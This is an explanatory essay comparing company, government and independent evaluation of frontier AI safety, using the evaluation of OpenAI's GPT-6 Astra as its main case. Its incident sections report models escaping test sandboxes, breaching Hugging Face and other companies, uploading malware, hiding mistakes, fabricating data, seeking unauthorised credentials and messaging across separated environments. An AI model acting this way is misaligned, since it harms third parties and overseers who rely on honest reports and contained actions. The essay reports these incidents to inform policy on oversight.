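# Who should evaluate AI safety: companies, governments or independent auditors

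## What a safety evaluation is and who can carry it out

A safety evaluation is a test or investigation of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. Serious harm includes help with building a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or damage from a system that acts outside the limits its operators set. Evaluators run these tests before a company releases a system and often afterwards, because companies keep changing their systems. Most of this testing concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the set of frontier systems changes as the technology advances.

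The tester can be the developer, a public body, or an organisation that belongs to neither. In 2026, all three tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published enough detail for a reader to follow the case step by step.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A safety evaluation starts with someone naming a harm. OpenAI does this in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for one that reaches the "Critical" level.

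A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal from a person. Astra's first results were strong, and on 7 August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing.

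The next step is to devise a test. OpenAI used several, including ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). It is built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must build an attack. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, which earns full marks.

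Astra scored 100%, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the score may be too high, because the model had probably seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI's staff therefore built a second version of the test with 20 serious flaws, which became public more recently, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about.

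A benchmark of known flaws is weak evidence about a threshold that concerns unknown ones, so OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They monitored it for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also successfully attacked the operating system within 12 hours.

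Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while the earlier model solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Deciding whether Astra meets the threshold takes judgment, because the internal and external results disagree on the point that matters. The expert tests that OpenAI describes also cover only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. That seems the right way to read mixed evidence, since a success shows that a capability exists, while a failure may only show that the testers did not elicit it. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

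Because of this judgment, attention turned to the safeguards. Jailbreaks are prompts that people or other models write to get past a model's refusals. On a set of them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also tested its monitoring and access controls.

The last step is the decision on release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, the top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September 2026 and planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. On the same day it published the system card, the usual name for a developer's report on a model's properties, its risks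 and the tests behind those findings. The card's section on safeguards summarises a longer internal report that OpenAI keeps private, partly because the details could help attackers.

A release decision can also cover which safeguards a model has and who can use it. Anthropic, another frontier developer, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 does not have those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners.

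### Testing a model and auditing a company

The capability tests on Astra all concerned a model's behaviour. An audit is broader because it checks a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. It uses evidence that is not all public and may include model evaluations.

OpenAI states, for instance, that it encrypts the stored copies of Astra and monitors every internal use in which the model can operate tools. To confirm either claim, an auditor would have to inspect the systems, read the logs and interview staff, because questioning the model would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, which means confirming a specific claim, and distinguish it from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing properties. They want auditors to do both and to look at the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.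 A thief may copy it, or it may do damage while staff use it internally.

An audit can establish that a company did what it said without establishing that its models are safe. If a company promises only that it "thought about safety", an auditor can confirm the promise and the public learns almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to measure companies against laws and good industry practice as well as their own claims. A company might also follow all its written procedures and still release a dangerous model if the tests in those procedures are poor.

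Writers use terms differently, so anyone comparing proposals has to check what each writer means by them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses "audit" for the whole field, including model tests, and divides it into audits of governance, security and the model.

Both kinds of work depend on access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer can. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set in training), its design and its training data. Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs. What an evaluator can learn from outputs alone can also depend on which version of the model the developer supplies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested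 a version of Astra without the usual refusals on biology, so it could measure the model's knowledge as well as its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. For an audit, access also includes board minutes, records of computing use and conversations with employees, and how much of this the auditor sees affects how much confidence the result deserves.

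### Three kinds of evaluator

In a company-run evaluation, a developer evaluates its own system. The practice grew out of the testing that developers did for themselves, which OpenAI formalized when it first published its framework in December 2023. Current examples include OpenAI's work on Astra and Anthropic's tests of its Claude models.

A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI systems itself. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that many documents still use. The present name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its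 term for AI, which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The UK AI Security Institute, also originally called a "Safety Institute", has run joint tests with the American centre.

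A third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor the government. Examples include Irregular, SecureBio and the research organisation METR. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of recent Claude models agreed with the company's own assessment. So far, third parties have evaluated frontier models mostly at the developer's invitation or under contract with it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms under either arrangement.

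Some lawmakers want public authorities to license or designate third-party evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). California passed the first American framework for regulating IVOs in September 2026, but it does not require developers to use them.

The term "third-party" can cover evaluators with very different ties to the developer. Stein and colleagues sort evaluators by these ties, putting outsiders whom the developer selects or pays in one group, and public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and independent academics in another. A laboratory under contract to OpenAI and an auditor appointed by a regulator therefore belong to different groups, although both are private organisations outside the company.

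### Four jobs that debates run together

OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, ran most of the tests, decided on release and now operates the system. Outsiders took part only in the testing. OpenAI can also rewrite the threshold, and in August 2026 it was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

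So there are four jobs here:

- writing the safety rules
- testing a system against them
- deciding whether the system may go into use
- operating it

One body does not have to do all of these tasks. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a school tutor that an education company builds on a frontier model. Under their plan, lawmakers would decide which uses of AI need an independent check, and a standards body would set the criteria. An independent verification organization (IVO) with expertise in both AI and education would test the tutor, and a committee, not the education company, would choose that IVO. Kalkar and colleagues describe testers' findings as "evidence, not verdicts". A regulator, or the school as the buyer, could use the findings to decide whether to allow the tutor into the classroom, where the education company would run it.

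Much confusion about AI oversight comes from treating the four jobs as one. A person can want a government laboratory to test every powerful model and still object to requiring a government licence to release one. CAISI's published list of duties, for example, includes leading evaluations but not approving releases. Someone else may trust a company to run its system from day to day but not to judge its own test results. A poll question about who should "oversee" AI cannot distinguish between these views.

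### What to look for in an evaluator

Stein and colleagues compare auditors by four qualities. Independence means having no stake in the result. Competence is the skill to design the right tests and interpret them correctly. Access covers the models, documents and people the evaluator can reach, and capacity means having enough staff and money to do the work. An arrangement that must work even when the company is reluctant, and must convince outsiders, needs two more qualities. Authority is the power to demand evidence and ensure that findings have consequences, and public acceptance is the willingness of the people at risk to rely on the result.

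No one kind of evaluator is strongest on all six. A developer knows its own model best and has full access to it, but it loses money when a test delays a release. A public body has no product to sell and can hold legal powers that no private tester has, but it may lack time or staff. The UK AI Security Institute could not finish its planned tests of how Astra behaves under monitoring during long tasks, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Third-party evaluators can offer rare expertise, such as SecureBio's in virology, but they usually depend on the developer for access and often for payment. Few people are qualified to do evaluations, and Kalkar and colleagues note that this group overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

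The qualities also conflict with each other. Stein and colleagues argue that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private firms, but that private firms do poor work when they share the interests of the company they examine. An evaluator can build competence, capacity and access over time, but independence is harder to add later because it depends largely on who appoints the evaluator and who pays.

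## When a company tests its own AI

A developer that evaluates its own model usually also writes the safety rules, decides whether to release the model and runs the system. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of how they do this. Enough went wrong at both companies in 2026 to test the arguments for and against this arrangement.

### From the threshold to the release decision

Like OpenAI, Anthropic starts from thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one, for example, for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another, for models that automate AI research, shows how much a company has to judge for itself. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if the pace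 of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency with which they use it each year, multiplying the "effective" scale of their models by nine. At double the pace, they would multiply it by 81 in a year, because two ordinary years give 9 × 9. An outsider could not apply this test without the company's figures on costs and research output. Even with those figures, people could disagree about what caused the speed-up, and under the policy the decision is Anthropic's.

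A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic used to promise that it would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded groups could not reliably get past the safeguards or exploit a stolen copy of the model. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

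OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes building tests from a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about, and running them throughout training and deployment. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks is a careful example of self-testing. The company pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and in February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all of those outsiders together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system and compared it with the rewards programmes it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Outsiders' results are a good benchmark because a company cannot lower them as easily as a target it invents, but Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself.

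Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is not an outside opinion. Not every developer publishes this much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of system cards as uneven and notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

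After testing, OpenAI's leaders decide what to do on the advice of their own Safety Advisory Group. The bodies that oversee such decisions are also part of the companies' own structures. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as places to take serious concerns.

Charnock and colleagues also collected the promises about outside testing in three developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it can keep its promise without letting an outsider test a particular model. Anthropic makes one firmer promise, that at least one disinterested outside party will review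 its Risk Reports if its models reach the threshold for automated research. It also writes that, in the end, third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

### Why companies might be the right testers

A company's employees can query any version of a model at any time, including versions from the middle of training, and look through the logs behind an odd result. Outsiders usually cannot do these things, and they have less access than employees even when a company invites them in. When METR investigated one of the 2026 incidents on site at OpenAI, for instance, its staff could not query the model involved.

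Employees can also act quickly, whereas an outside evaluator might first have to negotiate a contract. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers found that the new model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI dropped the release days or weeks before the planned launch, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

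Charnock and colleagues favour outside assessment but acknowledge that evaluators who work inside a company may see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Secrecy also matters because some test results would help attackers.

These advantages are real, but not all of them justify excluding outsiders. A company can share its access, so the value of access is a reason to give outsiders more of it. Charnock and colleagues propose doing this, and would protect secrets by vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take out of the building.

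The companies' expertise also has gaps. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI wrote that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations "had not captured" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a likely reason for such misses: some behaviour appears only over time, so short tests can overlook it.

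Speed is the hardest advantage to replace. Developers change their models constantly, and no outside organisation could retest every version.

### The request for self-policing

The US administration wants companies to take the lead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and form board committees to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to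 computer systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

Trump and his officials gave several reasons. Trump said he would "never stifle" a technology bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the United States was well ahead. He also said that AI was already regulated through the Justice Department and the FBI (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Earlier that month, a White House official argued that the companies have the most expertise. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official told Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The official added that companies can slow down their own models if they think the situation is dire.

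The companies' expertise is a reason to let them run tests. Concern about holding back growth is a reason not to require release licences, but it is not a reason to avoid government testing. Prosecutors and the FBI mostly act after someone has broken the law, while a safety evaluation is meant to find the danger first.

The accord calls for an outside auditor as well as self-testing, but its weakness is enforcement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The same article contrasts this with car safety, where a government agency crashes the cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

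### The tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models from four developers got into the systems of real organisations during tests. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating models in an environment that should have restricted their internet access. The models escaped, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI disclosed the breach and described it as its most severe event of this kind, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

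Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. UK government testers reported a separate case. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

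Supporters of company-run testing can argue that these tests exposed a dangerous tendency, and that the companies then told the public about it. Critics can answer that the tests themselves harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, accepted part of the blame, telling them that models had improved faster than the company expected but that it could also change some things internally. The incidents are therefore better evidence about whether a company can contain a model during a test than about whether it can measure what the model can do, since a company may be able to do the second without the first.

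### Three objections to self-testing

Critics are right that the company chooses the tests, decides what to publish and gains when its model passes, but these problems are not equally serious.

Companies do not always pass their own models, even though they have a stake in the result. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

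Still, these decisions came when the companies were under heavy pressure. OpenAI announced its own the day before the White House meeting, after months of reports about misbehaving agents, and Zeff calls it a rare case. Nobody knows what the same companies would do in a quieter year with a competitor about to overtake them. Anthropic's own policy gives grounds for doubt. The company stopped promising strict safeguards regardless of its rivals because a developer that paused alone could fall behind while the least careful ones set the pace. This is a reasonable argument, but it concedes that competition affects what a company will hold itself to. (The best experimental evidence on how a financial tie changes an inspector's reports comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.)

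Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision, but wrote in a post that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing" (shared by lamplighter, 2026, in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). Amodei (2026) also allows for compulsion, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

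Choosing the tests gives a company a less obvious kind of influence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the field is moving too fast. That is probably right, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But a company that is free to change its tests can make them harder or easier. OpenAI made its tests harder when it suspected that Astra had seen the old software flaws. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, and its August Risk Report describes new versions of two thresholds. Such changes can be improvements, but readers can judge them only if the company shows the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

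Commercial habits can also shape the tests. Curi reports that some evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to her of a "performance-only view of the world".

Control over publication is the most serious of the three problems. Companies have disclosed results that embarrassed them, which is the usual reply to this concern, but some disclosures are stronger evidence of candour than others. When a model breaks into another organisation, that organisation may notice, so the developer has good reason to disclose it first. OpenAI's 16 September disclosure of six incidents is stronger evidence, because in several of them the misbehaviour took place inside the company's own training and testing, where outsiders had little chance of seeing it.

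The timing reflects less well on OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company promised a standard for disclosing such incidents after new press reports about its agents' behaviour on the public internet. Other incidents from June became public only in late September, according to a BBC article that lamplighter excerpted. Even after a long run of honest disclosures, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, a company has kept to itself.

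### OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents

OpenAI tried to answer part of this criticism with a voluntary procedure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin describe:

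| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, with no fixed limit; OpenAI may issue an early notice |

If reviewers decide against telling the public about an incident, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, though security and legal duties can delay the details. Curi reports that outside auditors take part in the more complex cases.

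The six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework illustrate what it covers. Models hid mistakes, made up data they could not find, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, and put files on the public internet, in one case despite instructions to use only local files. Some also exchanged messages between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

Fixed deadlines are better than publishing whenever it suits the company, but they don't help until someone notices the problem. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six behaviours in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, 11 months before publication. Complex cases that involve a third party have no fixed deadline, though they are the most likely to hurt outsiders. An employee's final appeal is to the leaders of the company that the report would embarrass. Henry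 Papadatos, who directs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but relied only on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

### What to look for in a company's safety report

A company's own report can still be the most detailed evidence available about a model. A reader should look for:

- the thresholds, when the company set them, and every change since the last report
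- which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, and how long they let it work
- unfavourable results, and tests that the company planned but did not finish
- the risks from the company's own use of the model before release, as well as from customers' use
- who tested the model from outside, what they could not see, and a link to findings in their own words
- what the company removed from the public version, and whether the missing material could change the conclusion
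- for each incident, the dates on which it happened, someone noticed it and the company published it
- who approved the release, and what result would have stopped it

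## When a government tests AI

A government evaluator could reduce a company's control over its own test results, because the state can compel companies to answer. How much it helps depends on what the law lets it demand, how much money it has, and whether its superiors let it publish. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union handle these matters differently.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
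|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department | AI Office, in the European Commission |
| Legal basis | Executive decisions and voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, a 2024 law |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, if the Office demands it |
| What it tests | Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks; Chinese models | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, behaviour under monitoring | Compliance with the Act; large-scale ("systemic") risks |
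| What it publishes | Guidance and assessments of Chinese models; its other model reports stopped in June 2026 | Its own reports, and findings in developers' system cards | No general duty to publish |
| Money | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget |

### Voluntary testing in Britain, legal powers in the EU

The UK institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model, but it has a strong record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the American centre. The institute also has close ties to the rest of the British state: it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September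 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

The institute's weak point is that it depends on the consent of American companies, and perhaps of their government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the new American testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute has no legal way to regain its early access.

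The EU's AI Office has legal powers. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, so the company still runs the first evaluation. The Office can demand the developer's documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted or withdrawn.

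The Act gave the Commission these enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026, and using them requires skilled staff. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handle policy, research and support for industry. The Commission sought outside contractors, in a tender worth about €9 million, to help evaluate risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### How the American centre changed

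The Biden administration created the American centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In February 2025 the new Trump administration targeted it in mass firings of probationary employees, as Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported. Most of its staff were probationary, but support in Congress and from technology companies helped it survive, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). It became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in the autumn of 2026.

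In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

The centre also lost two directors between April and July. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has filled in since. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna asked for the reasons (Khanna, 2026).

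In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In an article that ABC News carried in November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because NIST lists assessments published after the instruction, covering three Chinese models. In December the centre was also inviting comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

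CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at cyberattacks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The results on safeguards and security were mixed. CAISI didn't need the developer's permission to test GLM-5.2 because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

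American readers can therefore see their government's assessment of a Chinese model but not of one made in California. Khanna's letter cites reports that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former government officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

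### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order behind these changes on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a review with several steps:

- Agencies develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models meet it. Those become "covered frontier models".
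- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. The classified tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall below the threshold. The order does not name the centre, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST.

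The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but still had not made it public by mid-October. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

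According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part, rather than a single office. The government also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to the released product, but leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

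The framework leaves out open models, although nobody can recall one after its release. The centre can test an open model once it is public, but by then it is too late to delay the release.

There are also doubts about how voluntary the review is. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

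The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the review is "voluntary" in name only. That is a fair inference about the pressure on companies, since any developer considering a refusal knows what happened to Anthropic. But the review has no published requirements for approval, which are the main thing a real licensing system would offer.

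### What a government brings to the work

A government's clearest advantage is legal authority, as the June events show. The Commerce Department got two leading models switched off within hours, which no private auditor could do. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the results seemed to have little influence on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

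Governments also have secret knowledge of threats. An intelligence agency may know which software flaws foreign hackers already use and which skills those hackers lack, so it can better judge whether a model would give them something new. This is a good reason to involve the NSA, and the British institute's links to the intelligence services may have contributed to its success. It supports government testing for cyberattack and weapons risks more strongly than for a model's tendency to deceive its users, where intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage.

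A public tester also has no money at stake in a release, although officials can have political reasons to want a particular result.

Finally, voters can replace a government, and legislators can question it between elections. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to explain the blocked reports. Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues asked about standards they considered opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Private testers don't face this kind of questioning. But the legislators were asking for basic facts, and voters can hardly judge the government's testing if they can't see the results.

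### Political direction

Critics of the centre's move towards the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but the June instruction shows that officials are willing to keep results from the public.

Others see the move as an opportunity, and told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. The argument about prominence is plausible. In June the people deciding what to do about Anthropic's models included the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, while the centre had only a small part in the discussion. Working closer to political leaders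 need not stop the centre from publishing, since the British institute is close to the prime minister's office and still publishes its findings.

The hope that the centre would get more money is weaker, because Congress sets its budget. A tester that gains influence by moving closer to the president may also find it harder to publish findings the president dislikes. The White House could address this concern by letting the centre release its reports without approval.

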